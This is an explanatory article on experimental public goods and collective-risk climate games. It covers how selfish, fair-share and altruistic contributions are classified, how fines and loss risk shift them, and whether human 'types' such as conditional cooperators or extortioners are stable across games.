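# Selfish, fair-share and altruistic contributions in repeated public goods games, and how punishment changes their mix

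## The game, the three contributions and the forms of punishment

A public goods game is a laboratory exercise in which each member of a group decides how much of their own money to contribute to a common fund that benefits everyone in the group, regardless of who contributed. Economists and psychologists use it to study the temptation to free ride, which means benefiting from others' contributions while keeping one's own money. Most experiments repeat the decision for several rounds, often ten, and pay participants real money at the end. Participants usually sit at separate computers and do not know who else is in their group.

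Some versions of the game offer only three contributions in each round: nothing, a middle amount that matches an equal share of what the group needs, and a maximum. *Assessing the impact of costly punishment and group size in collective-risk climate dilemmas* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2016) calls these selfishness, fairness and altruism. In its experiment, raising the probability of a fine for giving nothing reduced both zero and maximal contributions. The fine did not apply to players who gave the maximum, so the drop in maximal contributions needs another explanation, which depends a good deal on the rules of the game.

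### The linear game

In a linear public goods game, the experimenter multiplies the fund by a fixed number and splits the result equally among the players. Fehr and Gächter (1999) used four players with 20 units each and a multiplier of 1.6 in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, and Giamattei and Llavador (2020) use the same values for a classroom version in *Public goods game*.

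Each unit put into the fund grows to 1.6 units, and each of the four players gets 0.4 units. The contributor gives 1 unit and gets back 0.4, losing 0.6. The other three gain 1.2 in total, so the group is 0.6 richer. These amounts are the same for the first unit and the twentieth, whatever the other players give.

| Choices in one round | A player who gives 20 earns | A player who gives 0 earns | Group total |
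|---|---|---|---|
| All four give 0 | – | 20 | 80 |
| One gives 20, three give 0 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| Three give 20, one gives 0 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| All four give 20 | 32 | – | 128 |

A player earns 12 units more by giving nothing than by giving everything, whatever the other three do. If the others give nothing, the player earns 20 units by giving nothing and 8 by giving everything. If the others give everything, the player earns 44 and 32 respectively. But if all four players reason this way and give nothing, each earns 20 units instead of the 32 they would have earned if all had given everything.

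Fehr and Gächter write the earnings of player *i* in a round as *y* − *gᵢ* + *a*Σ*gⱼ*, where *y* is the starting sum, *gᵢ* is the player's contribution, Σ*gⱼ* is the total of all contributions, and *a* is the return to each player from one unit in the fund (0.4 in the example). The dilemma exists whenever *a* is below 1 and *a* times the number of players is above 1. In theory, repetition does not remove the dilemma if everyone knows which round is the last. Players who care only about money give nothing in that round, so they have no reason to build goodwill in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

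In this linear game, giving more always raises the group's total, up to the last unit anyone owns. Full contribution is the only amount that stands out as a joint goal, so a player who gives half has gone only halfway towards it. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, describe full contribution as the natural focal point, meaning the outcome that players are likely to notice and expect one another to aim for.

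### The collective-risk game

The collective-risk game, which Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008 to imitate climate negotiations, has no multiplier. The group has to collect a target sum over several rounds, and the fund only protects the money that players have left. They keep whatever they have not paid in if the group reaches the target, but may lose all of it if the group falls short. This threshold suits the problems the game is meant to represent. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* compares reaching or missing the target to limiting global warming to 1.5 °C or failing to.

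Jiang and colleagues gave each player 20 units and put the players in groups of two, five or ten. In each of ten rounds, a player could contribute 0, 1 or 2 units. The target was ten units per member, so a group of five needed 50. A group that fell short lost its savings with probability *L*, which was 0.5 in most sessions. Between rounds, players saw the group's contribution for that round and how much was still missing.

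Contributions beyond the target bring no extra benefit. Jiang and colleagues quizzed their participants on this before the game. In one question, a player has contributed 12 units and the other four have together contributed 40. The group has 52 units against a target of 50, and the player keeps 8, minus a small share of the cost of fines. If she had contributed 10, the group would still have reached the target and she would have kept 2 more units. In the other question, the group reaches only 49, so all five players face an even chance of losing everything they have left. Because players choose simultaneously, they can easily overshoot the target. If the group is 2 units short in the last round and all five players contribute 1 unit, three of those units are wasted.

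The target also creates a middle choice that the linear game lacks. Fifty units split among five players over ten rounds comes to 1 unit per player per round, which is the middle item on the menu. A player can work this out without knowing anything about the others. Wang and colleagues found that players were also drawn to such a choice in a simpler threshold game, in which pairs had to reach a fixed sum in every round. The most common outcome was that both players gave half of what they had, just enough to reach the sum. In the linear version of their experiment, pairs with equal resources gave about 70 percent.

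An equal split is only one way to reach the target. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, point out that the game has many Nash equilibria, in which no player can earn more by changing only their own choice. If missing the target means certain loss, one equilibrium is a group in which half the players contribute 2 units in every round and the other half contribute nothing. If any contributor gave less, the group would miss the target, and the others would only lose money by contributing. A group in which nobody contributes is also an equilibrium, because no single player can reach the target alone. A player in this game therefore has to guess what the others will do, whereas in the linear game contributing nothing is always the most profitable choice.

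### Selfish, fair-share and altruistic acts

When players can contribute 0, 1 or 2 units in a round, contributing 0 is a selfish act, contributing 1 is a fair-share act, and contributing 2 is an altruistic act. Jiang and colleagues call a player who gives 0 a "free rider".

These words are labels for amounts and don't necessarily reflect a player's motives. Suppose a group of five has collected 48 of its 50 units before the last round, there are no fines, and the loss probability is 0.5. A player with 12 units left expects the other four to contribute nothing. If she contributes 2, the group reaches the target and she keeps 10 for certain. If she contributes 0, she keeps 12 half the time and nothing the other half, which is worth 6 on average. A purely self-interested player would therefore make the altruistic contribution of 2. The fair-share contribution of 1 is the worst of the three,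 because it leaves the group at 49 and is worth only 5.5 on average.

The label "selfish" can also mislead. A player who contributes 2 units in each of the first five rounds has covered her ten-unit share. If she then contributes nothing, she is hardly exploiting anybody, yet each of her last five choices counts as a selfish act. Nor can we tell from the amount alone whether a player chose the fair-share act out of a sense of fairness or because it was the cheapest way to avoid a fine.

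### Acts and types

A player may contribute for five rounds and then stop, so it also matters whether a study counts acts or types. An act is one choice in one round. A type is a category a researcher assigns to a person, based on their choices over a whole game or in a separate test. The two counts can give very different pictures of the same behaviour.

Abou Chakra and Traulsen, who studied the game with computer simulations, classify players by their total contributions. In a game of four rounds, a defector contributes 0, a fair sharer 4 and an altruist 8. There are 19 ways to contribute 4, including 1 unit every round or 0, 0, 2 and 2. A player who follows the second pattern is a fair sharer by total, but a count of individual acts would record two selfish choices and two altruistic ones. When the risk of loss was high, the dominant pattern in their simulations was to contribute nothing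 in the first half of the game and the whole fair share in the second.

If such a player switched to contributing 1 unit every round, the counts of selfish and altruistic acts would both fall, but the player's total contribution would stay the same. So when the proportions of the three choices change, some people may have become more or less generous, or the same people may have spread the same money differently across rounds.

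Jiang and colleagues describe three behaviours in one place and "classes of players" in another, and they give no rule for classifying a person from ten choices. It is therefore safer to read their percentages as shares of choices rather than of players.

### Three kinds of penalty

A central fine is a penalty applied automatically under the rules of the game. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, with an announced probability *p*, called the punishment risk, every group member who had contributed 0 in that round was fined 3 units. Each fine also cost 1 unit to impose, which the whole group shared equally. In a group of five with one zero contributor, a fine therefore cost that player 3.2 units and each of the others 0.2.

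This fine applies only to players who pay nothing in the current round, regardless of what they paid earlier. Paying either 1 or 2 units avoids it. One unit is therefore the least sufficient contribution, the smallest amount a player thinks is enough, for avoiding the fine. It is also enough to reach the target if everyone pays it in every round.

A central fine can vary in its probability and in its size, and the two are easy to confuse. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) wrote in the abstract of their journal article, *Deterrence through punishment can resolve collective risk dilemmas in carbon emission games*, that larger groups need "larger fines", but they kept the fine at 3 units and varied its probability. The preprint *Deterrence or Punishment?* (2026) describes a repeated public goods experiment with three schemes that have the same expected punishment but combine detection probability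 and severity differently.

In peer punishment, the players themselves decide whether to punish. In the experiment by Fehr and Gächter, each player first saw what every other member of the group had contributed, and could then assign each of them up to ten punishment points. Every point removed a tenth of the recipient's earnings from that round. The punisher paid 1 unit for one point, 9 for five and 30 for ten. In the earlier linear example, three players give 20 and earn 24 while a fourth gives nothing and earns 44. If each of the three spends 1 unit to assign the free rider one point, his earnings drop to 30.8, less than the 32 he would have earned by contributing everything.

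No fixed contribution is safe under such a rule, because players can punish any amount they dislike, including a high one. However, Fehr and Gächter found that punishment grew heavier the further a player fell below the group's standard. Someone who gives 10 units may therefore go unpunished among others who give 10 but be punished heavily among others who give 20. Peer punishment also allows a second kind of free riding, in which a player contributes to the fund but leaves others to pay for punishment. To avoid this problem, Jiang and colleagues charged the cost of each fine to the whole group.

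Even without fines, the collective-risk game penalises a shortfall in the group's total, because every player bears the loss that follows a missed target. Suppose a group of five stops at 49 units, one short of the target, and the loss occurs. A player who contributed 15 units loses her last 5, and a player who contributed 4 loses his remaining 16. He loses more because he kept more, but she could have protected herself only by contributing the missing unit too.

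An experiment can combine these penalties, as the one by Jiang and colleagues does. Players then have two reasons to contribute. Contributing 1 unit is always enough to avoid the fine, but the amount needed to save the group depends on what everyone else contributes. Which of the three choices does punishment remove, and what do the players who would have made those choices do instead?

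## How participants divide when nobody is punished

Judging the effect of a fine requires knowing how many players are selfish, fair-share or altruistic without one. Milinski and colleagues measured this in the 2008 experiment that introduced the collective-risk game, and the three labels come from their study.

### Three levels of risk

Milinski and colleagues formed 30 groups of six and gave every player 40 euros. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common fund, which had to reach 120 euros by the end. The money was meant to pay for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. An equal share was 20 euros per player, or 2 euros a round. If a group fell short, its members faced a chance of losing everything they had left, which was 90 percent for ten of the groups, 50 percent for another ten and 10 percent for the remaining ten.

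The target's value to a group depends on this probability. The table shows a player's average earnings in euros when the group follows the same pattern in all ten rounds.

| What the six players do | 90% loss probability | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give 0 | 4 | 20 | 36 |
| All give 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All give 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five give 2, one gives 0: each of the five | 2 | 10 | 18 |
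| Five give 2, one gives 0: the one | 4 | 20 | 36 |

At 90 percent risk, reaching the target through equal shares earns each player five times as much on average as giving nothing. At 50 percent the two are worth the same on average, although equal shares guarantee 20 euros and giving nothing brings either 40 euros or none. At 10 percent a group does best to ignore the target. The last two rows show that if one player gives nothing while the other five pay their shares, the group misses the target and each of the five can expect only half as much as he can. So a player who expects the group to fail has reason to hold back at any level of risk.

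The groups responded strongly to the loss probability:

| Loss probability | Groups that reached 120 euros | Average sum collected (euros) | Members who gave at least 20 euros (average, out of six) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | 118.2 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | 92.2 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | 73.0 | 1.1 |

When the risk of loss was 90 percent, the groups that failed came close to the target. A group that stopped at 116 euros left each member with about 21 euros and a 90 percent chance of losing it. At 50 percent, most groups paid in but missed the target. If a group collected the average 92.2 euros and missed, each member could expect to keep about 12 euros, well below the 20 they would have averaged if everyone had paid the fair share or if nobody had paid anything. Even at 10 percent, players gave about 12 euros each, which is hard to explain by money alone. Some may have cared about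 the advertisement.

### From the first half of the game to the second

Milinski and colleagues also compared choices in rounds 1 to 5 with those in rounds 6 to 10. At 90 percent, selfish and fair-share acts both became less common and altruistic acts became more common. At 50 percent, selfish acts became more common and fair-share acts became much less common.

Players commonly started with the fair share of 2 euros, since that is enough if everyone gives it. If a few players give less, 2 euros each is no longer enough in later rounds. Suppose a group has collected 50 euros after five rounds instead of the 60 that equal shares would have produced. It needs 14 euros a round from then on, so at least one player has to give 4 in every remaining round even if all the others give 2.

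Whether anyone fills that gap depends on the risk of loss. If the group makes up the shortfall, its members finish with 20 euros each on average. If they all stop paying, each still has about 32 euros but may lose it, so the expected value is about 3 euros at a 90 percent loss probability and 16 at 50 percent. Continuing to pay is better in both cases, but at 50 percent the advantage is only about 4 euros, and a player gets it only if the others keep paying too. It is therefore not surprising that altruistic acts replaced fair-share acts at 90 percent, while selfish acts replaced them at 50 percent.

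The average sums also give a rough idea of the balance between selfish and altruistic acts. Compared with a fair-share act, a selfish act leaves the fund 2 euros lower and an altruistic act leaves it 2 euros higher, so the two are equally common in a group that exactly meets its target. In the average group at 90 percent, selfish acts outnumbered altruistic ones by about 1 of the 60 choices. The difference was about 14 at 50 percent and between 23 and 24 at 10 percent, so at least 39 percent of all choices at 10 percent were selfish.

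These figures count acts, so some of the players who gave 4 euros in the second half may simply have been paying late.

### Repeating the 90 percent game

Two later teams repeated the game at a 90 percent loss probability. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, removed the climate story and kept the amounts. Eight of their 12 groups reached the target. On average, groups gave close to the required 12 units per round, though giving dipped slightly after round 5 and recovered only in round 10. Players most often chose the middle amount, 2 units, but only 11 of the 72 chose it in every round. Most players who gave their fair share over the whole game used some mixture of 0, 2 and 4.

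Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2018), in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, recruited visitors aged 11 to 73 at a fair in Barcelona. All 24 groups whose members started with 40 euros each reached the 120-euro target. They paid more than 12 euros a round early on and stopped once they reached it. In the 2008 experiment, contributions were below the equal-share level for most of the game, and the successful groups caught up in the last rounds. A late contribution of zero in Barcelona therefore often came from someone whose group had already reached the target. The two experiments used the same amounts and loss probability, so the difference probably comes from the participants, the setting or the cause the money supported, which in Barcelona was planting trees in a nearby park.

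Complete success is unusual in this game. Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026) reviewed 165 sources in *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* and found that collective-risk games were the most common type, with 67 studies. Groups in these games frequently come close to the target but miss it, as half of the groups did in the 90 percent treatment in 2008.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues also tested games in which players did not know which round would be the last. These games still lasted ten rounds on average, but could end from round 8 onwards in one version and from round 6 in another. Players gave more in the early rounds. Fewer of them finished with exactly the fair share, and the groups giving less and giving more both grew. In both versions, players tended to give 4 after the others had given a lot and 0 after the others had given little.

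Knowing when the game ends seems to keep participants choosing the middle amount, since 2 units a round is the obvious choice only if everyone knows there will be ten rounds. When participants did not know this, the lowest and highest contributions became more common and the middle one less common, although the target, the loss probability and the three available amounts stayed the same.

### The linear game starts near half and declines

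Players of the linear game also start near the middle on average, although it has no target to suggest a fair share. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, by Burton-Chellew and West, combined data from 237 linear games without punishment, with 17,940 participants in total. First contributions averaged 49 percent of the money available, and contributions then fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. At that rate, a ten-round game would end at about 27 percent.

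Some recent experiments have found much higher contributions. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, ran games with 7,100 online participants under 360 sets of rules. In their first wave, players in games without punishment gave an average of 73 percent of their money over all rounds. In some of these games players could chat, and in some their money started in the common fund, so they had to withdraw it to keep it. Features like these may account for part of the difference.

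The review *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) describes contributions in games played only once as commonly bimodal, with peaks at giving nothing and giving everything. An average near one half therefore does not mean that most players give half.

More recent data show the same two peaks, though with many players in between. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pooled data from linear games with 2,938 participants. In the first round, 14.0 percent gave a tenth of their money or less, 27.6 percent gave nine tenths or more, and 58.4 percent gave something in between. The middle group covers eight tenths of the range, so if the people in it were spread evenly, each tenth would hold only about 7 percent of players, half as many as the lowest tenth and about a quarter as many as the highest.

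The size of the upper peak varies between games. At the start, 12 percent of players gave nearly everything in the seven-round games, 39 percent in the ten-round games and 43 percent in the thirty-round games. The games come from different original studies, so their length may not be the cause of these differences.

Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024), in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, had people decide only once. They gave most of their participants 100 units and let them contribute any whole number. Average contributions were between 40 and 50 percent, and they did not rise significantly when the researchers doubled the return on each unit. Struwe and colleagues found that individual contributions varied too much to explain this by most people following a fixed rule, such as giving nothing, half or everything, whatever the return.

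### Which contributions fall

A falling average could come from full contributors giving up, middling contributors giving less, or both. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025), 2,591 villagers in Honduras played ten rounds in fixed groups of five. Each player received 12 lempiras per round, and the researchers doubled the group's contributions and divided them equally. Average giving fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6.

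The number of players who gave nothing rose from 165 (6 percent) in the first round to 224 (9 percent) in the last. The number who gave all 12 lempiras stayed between about 218 and 237. Most of the change was among players who gave amounts in between. The group giving 0 to 3 lempiras nearly doubled, while the group giving 8 to 10 shrank steadily. After the third round, contributions split into a lower and a higher cluster.

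In these villages, zero contributions became more common while full contributions hardly changed. This can happen because nothing in the linear game requires one player to make up for another's missing contribution. The Honduran decline was also milder than the average decline that Burton-Chellew and West found, possibly because the players did not know how many rounds there would be and so could not plan to stop giving at the end.

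In the games that Hausladen and colleagues pooled, some players began by contributing near the maximum and then dropped abruptly to almost nothing. They dropped in different rounds, so the average contribution fell gradually even though many individual declines were sudden.

### Why contributions decline

There are two main explanations for the decline. In one, most players are conditional cooperators, who are willing to give about as much as they expect from others, or slightly less. They start out expecting too much, see some members of the group give less, and lower their own contributions. Because each aims at or just below the others' level, the average keeps falling.

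Burton-Chellew and West favour the other explanation, which is that many players begin confused about what contributing costs them and gradually learn to keep their money. They argue that this learning should be faster when a player's own choice has a larger effect on her earnings. They measure that effect as

(1 − *a*) / [(1 − *a*) + *a*(*n* − 1)],

where *a* is again the return from one unit in the fund and *n* is the number of players. The top of the fraction is what a player loses by contributing everything, and the second term below it is the most she can gain from the others. With four players and a return of 0.4, the result is one third. With 12 players it is only 12 percent, because what the others do largely drowns out the cost of her own contribution.

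To test this, Burton-Chellew and West had people put money into a "black box" without knowing that other people's choices affected their payout, so they could not be reacting to unfairness. In groups of three with a return of 0.4, contributions fell from 46 to 15 percent over 16 rounds. In groups of 12, or with a return of 0.8, contributions ended just above 50 percent. The 237 published games followed the same pattern, with faster declines where players had more influence over their own earnings. Explanations based on concern for others did not predict the rates of decline as well.

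This is good evidence that learning contributes to the decline, but it does not show that first contributions are mere mistakes. Only 2.8 percent of participants in the main experiment by Struwe and colleagues said they had not fully understood the task. Those who said they wanted to increase the group's welfare gave about 24 percentage points more, and people who expected more from others also gave more. Self-reports can be wrong, and participants who make a single decision have no time to learn. Still, confusion alone is unlikely to produce such a close match between people's stated aims and their contributions.

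Players in repeated linear games also follow one another. Papamichalis and colleagues estimate that a change in what the rest of the group gave in one round shifts a player's contribution in the next by almost the same amount, so low giving spreads. Fernández Domingos and colleagues found no significant link between the two in their collective-risk game with a known last round. In the groups that succeeded, players showed a weak tendency to give slightly more after the others had given less.

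## Whether a type is a person or a choice

The idea that contributions decline because most players are conditional cooperators is a claim about people, so researchers testing it have to classify the players. They can count the choices in each round, add up what each player gave over the whole game, fit a statistical pattern to each player's record, or ask players how much they would give for every possible level of giving by others. The same person can be classified differently depending on the method.

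### One player under four methods

Suppose six people play the collective-risk game. Each has 40 pounds and can give 0, 2 or 4 pounds a round, and the group needs 120 pounds after ten rounds. One of the six, Anna, has this record:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna gives | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The other five give, on average | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

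The other five give 102 pounds altogether and Anna gives 18, so the group just reaches its target.

Counting choices is the simplest method. Anna made four selfish choices, three fair-share choices and three altruistic ones. A researcher adds these to everyone else's choices and reports the share of each type, without classifying Anna herself. Milinski and colleagues compared the two halves of their 2008 game this way.

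Sorting players by total contribution does classify Anna as a free rider, because she gave 18 pounds and her equal share was 20. If she had given 2 pounds in the last round, she would have been a fair player. This method has the advantage of treating early and late payers alike, but it can classify two people differently because of a single choice. Milinski and Innocenti (2026), in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, sorted 540 students by this rule and found that 35 percent had given less than their equal share.

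To classify players statistically, a researcher looks for a rule that fits each player's record. Anna gave 4 pounds whenever the others had averaged 2.8 or more in the round before, 2 pounds when they had averaged 2.0 or 2.4, and nothing when they had averaged 1.6 or less. A line fitted through these points rises steeply, so Anna looks like a conditional cooperator. But the others gave less and less for most of the game, so a player who had simply planned to contribute early and then stop could have produced the same record.

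Kurzban and Houser (2005), in *Experiments investigating cooperative types in humans*, sorted people by their play in a group game into cooperators, free riders and reciprocators, who respond to what others do. The science news site innovations-report, in *Psychologists define personality types involved in group projects*, gives the shares as about 17 percent cooperators and 20 percent free riders, which leaves about 63 percent reciprocators. The three types earned about the same on average, which Kurzban and Houser took as a sign that the mixture is stable, since no type does well enough to displace the others.

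In the remaining method, a researcher ignores Anna's record and asks how much she would give in a linear game played once if the others gave nothing, a little, or a lot. She may well answer zero every time, because giving nothing is always the most profitable choice in that game. In the collective-risk game she had a reason to contribute, since missing the target would probably have cost her the money she had left. Anna would then be a free rider by her answers and her total, and a conditional cooperator by the fitted line, although she had made three altruistic choices.

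### Asking people for their rule

The best-known version of this questioning is in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001), in which 44 students in Zurich played a linear game with four players, 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4. Each student first chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a table showing what she would give for each whole-number average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. Economists call this the strategy method, because players state a full plan instead of a single choice.

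A die throw then picked one member of each group, whose contribution was set by her table. The other three made their ordinary contributions. If they gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, the average was 6, and a player who had written 5 on the line for 6 contributed 5. Any line could count, so a careless answer could cost money. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

Albrecht, Kube and Traxler (2016), in *Cooperation and Punishment*, later used the same table with 628 participants in Bonn. The two sets of results are fairly similar:

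| Answers in the table | Fischbacher and colleagues | Albrecht and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Give more when others give more (conditional cooperators) | 50% | 61% |
| Give nothing on every line (free riders) | 30% | 21% |
| Give more up to a point, then less | 14% | 9% |
| Other patterns | 7% | 10% |

Conditional cooperators in Zurich rarely gave more than the others. Only 12 percent of their entries were above the others' average on the same line, and just four of the 22 matched that average exactly throughout. This is direct evidence of the gap between their contributions and the others' that, according to the conditional-cooperation account, drives contributions down.

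The table also separates what people want from what they expect. Someone who gives nothing in an ordinary round may be selfish, or may be a conditional cooperator who thinks nobody else will contribute. Each line of the table specifies the others' contribution, so expectations no longer matter. The distinction isn't perfect in practice, though. The 13 Zurich students who wrote zero on every line still gave an average of 2 tokens as their ordinary contribution.

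It is unclear what the answers mean. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* considers confusion and anchoring, the habit of settling near whatever number one has just seen, as possible explanations, and notes that the same types appear when people play against computers. A computer has no earnings to protect and cannot be treated unfairly, so a person who contributes more when the computer does can hardly be returning a kindness. All the Zurich students had correctly answered ten questions about the rules, but understanding the payoffs does not prevent anchoring.

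The shares also vary with the population. In a repetition in Russia, listed in FORRT's replication record *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Herrmann and Thöni found a similar share of conditional cooperators but a different mix of the other types.

Even the number of types is partly the researcher's decision. Cluster analysis groups people whose 21 answers are similar, without predefined types. It tends to split conditional cooperators into a strong group, who match the others about one for one, and a weak group, who give roughly one token for every two. *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* (Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy, 2022) puts a quarter of its participants in the strong group, and these people changed their answers when the game's financial incentives changed. *The determinants of trust*, which covers six countries, treats conditional cooperation as a number for each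 person rather than a class, measuring how much more she gives for each extra unit from the others.

### An experiment with shared losses

Milinski and Innocenti tested whether repeated damage during the game would make people contribute more to preventing a catastrophe at the end. They ran the collective-risk game at the University of Nottingham in early 2023, with the same rules as in Anna's example and a 90 percent chance that a group would lose its remaining money if it missed the target. The money in the fund paid for tree planting. After each round, players saw what every member had given, listed by pseudonym in the same order, so they could follow one another through the game.

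Thirty groups of six played this basic version. Another sixty had to have collected 24, 48, 72 and 96 pounds in total by the end of rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8. In half of these groups, every member lost 1 pound each time the group missed a checkpoint. In the other half, the loss rose from 1 pound at the first checkpoint to 4, 8 and finally 16 pounds. A group whose members all gave their equal share every round passed every checkpoint at no extra cost, because the money also counted towards the final target. A group that missed all four checkpoints with rising losses lost 29 pounds per member. Its six members could then have given at most 66 pounds over the whole game, so it could no longer reach 120.

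Contributions rose before some of the checkpoints and fell afterwards. Only 9 of 30 groups passed all four checkpoints with constant losses, and 12 of 30 with rising losses. About as many groups reached the final target with checkpoints as in the basic version. Among groups that overshot the target by at least 2 pounds, the average excess was 4.6 pounds in the basic version, 6.8 with constant losses and 8.6 with rising losses. Milinski and Innocenti think that the more generous players were giving extra in case others held back.

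The number of people who did hold back was nearly the same in all three treatments:

| | No intermediate loss | Constant losses | Rising losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who gave less than 20 pounds, out of 180 | 65 (36%) | 65 (36%) | 60 (33%) |
| Correlation between first choice and total contribution | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

### Extortioners and the players who cover for them

Milinski and Innocenti call a player who gave less than 20 pounds an extortioner, and one who gave 20 or more a fair player. The idea of extortion comes from Press and Dyson's 2012 theory of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player earns more by betraying the other, though both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both betray. They proved that one player can use a strategy that secures an unfair share of the earnings while the opponent still does best by cooperating. In the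 collective-risk game, a player can give less and count on the others to make up the difference, because they would otherwise probably lose their savings.

The classification uses only a player's total contribution. It would label Anna an extortioner for contributing 18 pounds, although she may only have been following the others. That label describes a strategy, and a total below 20 pounds does not show that a player had one.

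How much the fair players have to pay depends on how many others hold back. If *k* players give *e* pounds each, each of the remaining players has to give (120 − *ke*)/(6 − *k*) on average. Suppose that every extortioner gives 12 pounds and keeps 28:

| Extortioners in the group | Each fair player must give (pounds) | Each fair player keeps (pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 21.60 | 18.40 |
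| 2 | 24 | 16 |
| 3 | 28 | 12 |
| 4 | 36 | 4 |
| 5 | 60 | impossible |

In the experiment, groups had between zero and five extortioners. Fair players gave more when their group had more extortioners, and they covered the shortfall in most groups, but not all of them shared the burden. With constant losses, 58 percent of fair players gave more than 20 pounds and the rest gave exactly 20. With rising losses, 54 percent gave more than 20.

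When there were four or five extortioners, the fair players could rarely make up the difference. One group with four extortioners succeeded because one fair player gave all 40 of her pounds and the other gave 28. The four extortioners must have given at least 52 pounds between them, so they kept an average of at most 27 pounds each.

### Are extortioners a fixed type?

The Max Planck Society, in *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026), called extortioners "a fixed behavioural type" that accounts for around 40 percent of participants. That is slightly high for this experiment, in which 190 of 540 participants (35 percent) were extortioners. Milinski and Innocenti take the 40 percent figure from earlier experiments and describe their own result as similar.

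The paper's evidence that a player's type is fixed is weaker than its wording suggests. Players' first choices correlated with their total contributions, but the total includes the first choice, so the two would be correlated even if players chose afresh every round. With ten unrelated choices that vary equally, the correlation would be 1/√10, or about 0.32. The observed values of 0.53 to 0.61 are well above that, so players did differ consistently from one another. But squaring these values shows that first choices account for only about 28 to 37 percent of the variation in how players ranked by total. Many players who started low must have ended up giving more, or the reverse.

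The steady number of extortioners is also weaker evidence for fixed types than it looks. The losses fell equally on everyone in the group, so a player who held back lost no more than one who paid. Paying saved a player money only if her own few pounds decided whether the group passed the checkpoint. Such losses give an individual little reason to stop free riding, so it isn't surprising that the mix stayed the same. The experiment did not include fines on players who gave nothing, which are a different incentive. Each student also took part in only one treatment, and the best test of whether a type is fixed is to watch the same person in more than one situation.

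### The same people in different groups

*The Ecology of Collective Action*, by Ones and Putterman, followed people from group to group. Its 192 participants, all Brown University undergraduates, played a linear public goods game in groups of four for 25 rounds. After each round they could pay to reduce one another's earnings. For the first five rounds, a computer put most participants in groups that mixed high and low contributors, so that differences in behaviour would depend more on the participants than on their groups. It then ranked these participants by how much they had contributed and how readily they had punished low contributors.

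In one treatment, the computer grouped people with others of similar rank for rounds 6 to 15 and then formed random groups for rounds 16 to 25. Another treatment reversed this order. A third, for comparison, used random groups throughout. Participants did not know how the computer chose their groups.

People's early contributions predicted their later ones when they were grouped with similar people straight away. The top-ranked groups gave close to everything they had, and the bottom-ranked groups gave about 40 percent in most rounds. In each of the four sessions, the order of the groups by contribution had at most one exception to the predicted order, which would happen by chance about 8 times in 10,000. But when people first spent ten rounds in random groups, the order of the groups within each session was no longer clearly different from chance.

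The same fading appears in individual contributions. This table shows how much of the variation in later contributions a player's average over the first five rounds explained:

| Later rounds | Similar groups first, then random | Random groups first, then similar |
|---|---|---|
| 6–15 | 53% | 27% |
| 16–20 | 26% | 3% |
| 25 | 4% | 0% |

The 53 percent is probably too high as a measure of individual tendency, since playing with similar people reinforces a person's existing behavior. The 27 percent is a better guide because it comes from random groups. The very low figures further down may understate persistence, because by then almost all groups in that treatment were giving a lot and there was less variation to explain. Still, how people began barely predicted what they did in the last round.

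How much people contributed depended on who was in their group. The bottom-ranked players gave noticeably more in round 6, when they were first grouped together, than in round 7. Ones and Putterman suggest that they had expected the same mix of people and punishment they had met before. Once they saw low contributions and little punishment, they quickly gave less. These players had the same history and inclinations in both rounds, so the change must have come from what they now expected of their group.

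In Ones and Putterman's theory, a player's first contribution depends on how strongly she wants to return cooperation, what she believes about the others, and how much punishment she expects from them. Two people with the same preferences can therefore start at different levels because one is more optimistic. A player who cares only about money may even contribute generously at first, if she believes her group includes conditional cooperators who will keep giving if she does, and then stop near the end. A researcher who sorts people by their total contribution over ten rounds could easily mistake her for a fair player.

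Other work also finds both stable tendencies and a strong influence from the group. Burlando and Guala (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agents in Public Goods Experiments*, classified players by four methods and then grouped them with others of the same type. Average contributions were higher, and the usual decline reappeared in groups of pure free riders, so the types predicted behaviour. The types Kurzban and Houser identified remained stable when people moved between groups, but Kurzban told innovations-report that even the most cooperative people tend to wait and see when grouped with free riders.

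Researchers have less often checked whether different tests classify the same person the same way. Fischbacher and colleagues asked their students to fill in the table again after the experiment, with no money at stake, and got almost the same answers. This suggests that the students weren't answering carelessly, but it is little evidence that their answers would stay the same over weeks or across games. A shorter test has only three questions, about a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds. Researchers had used both tests to classify people, but *Conditional cooperation* (2023) found no earlier systematic comparison of the two and set out to make one.

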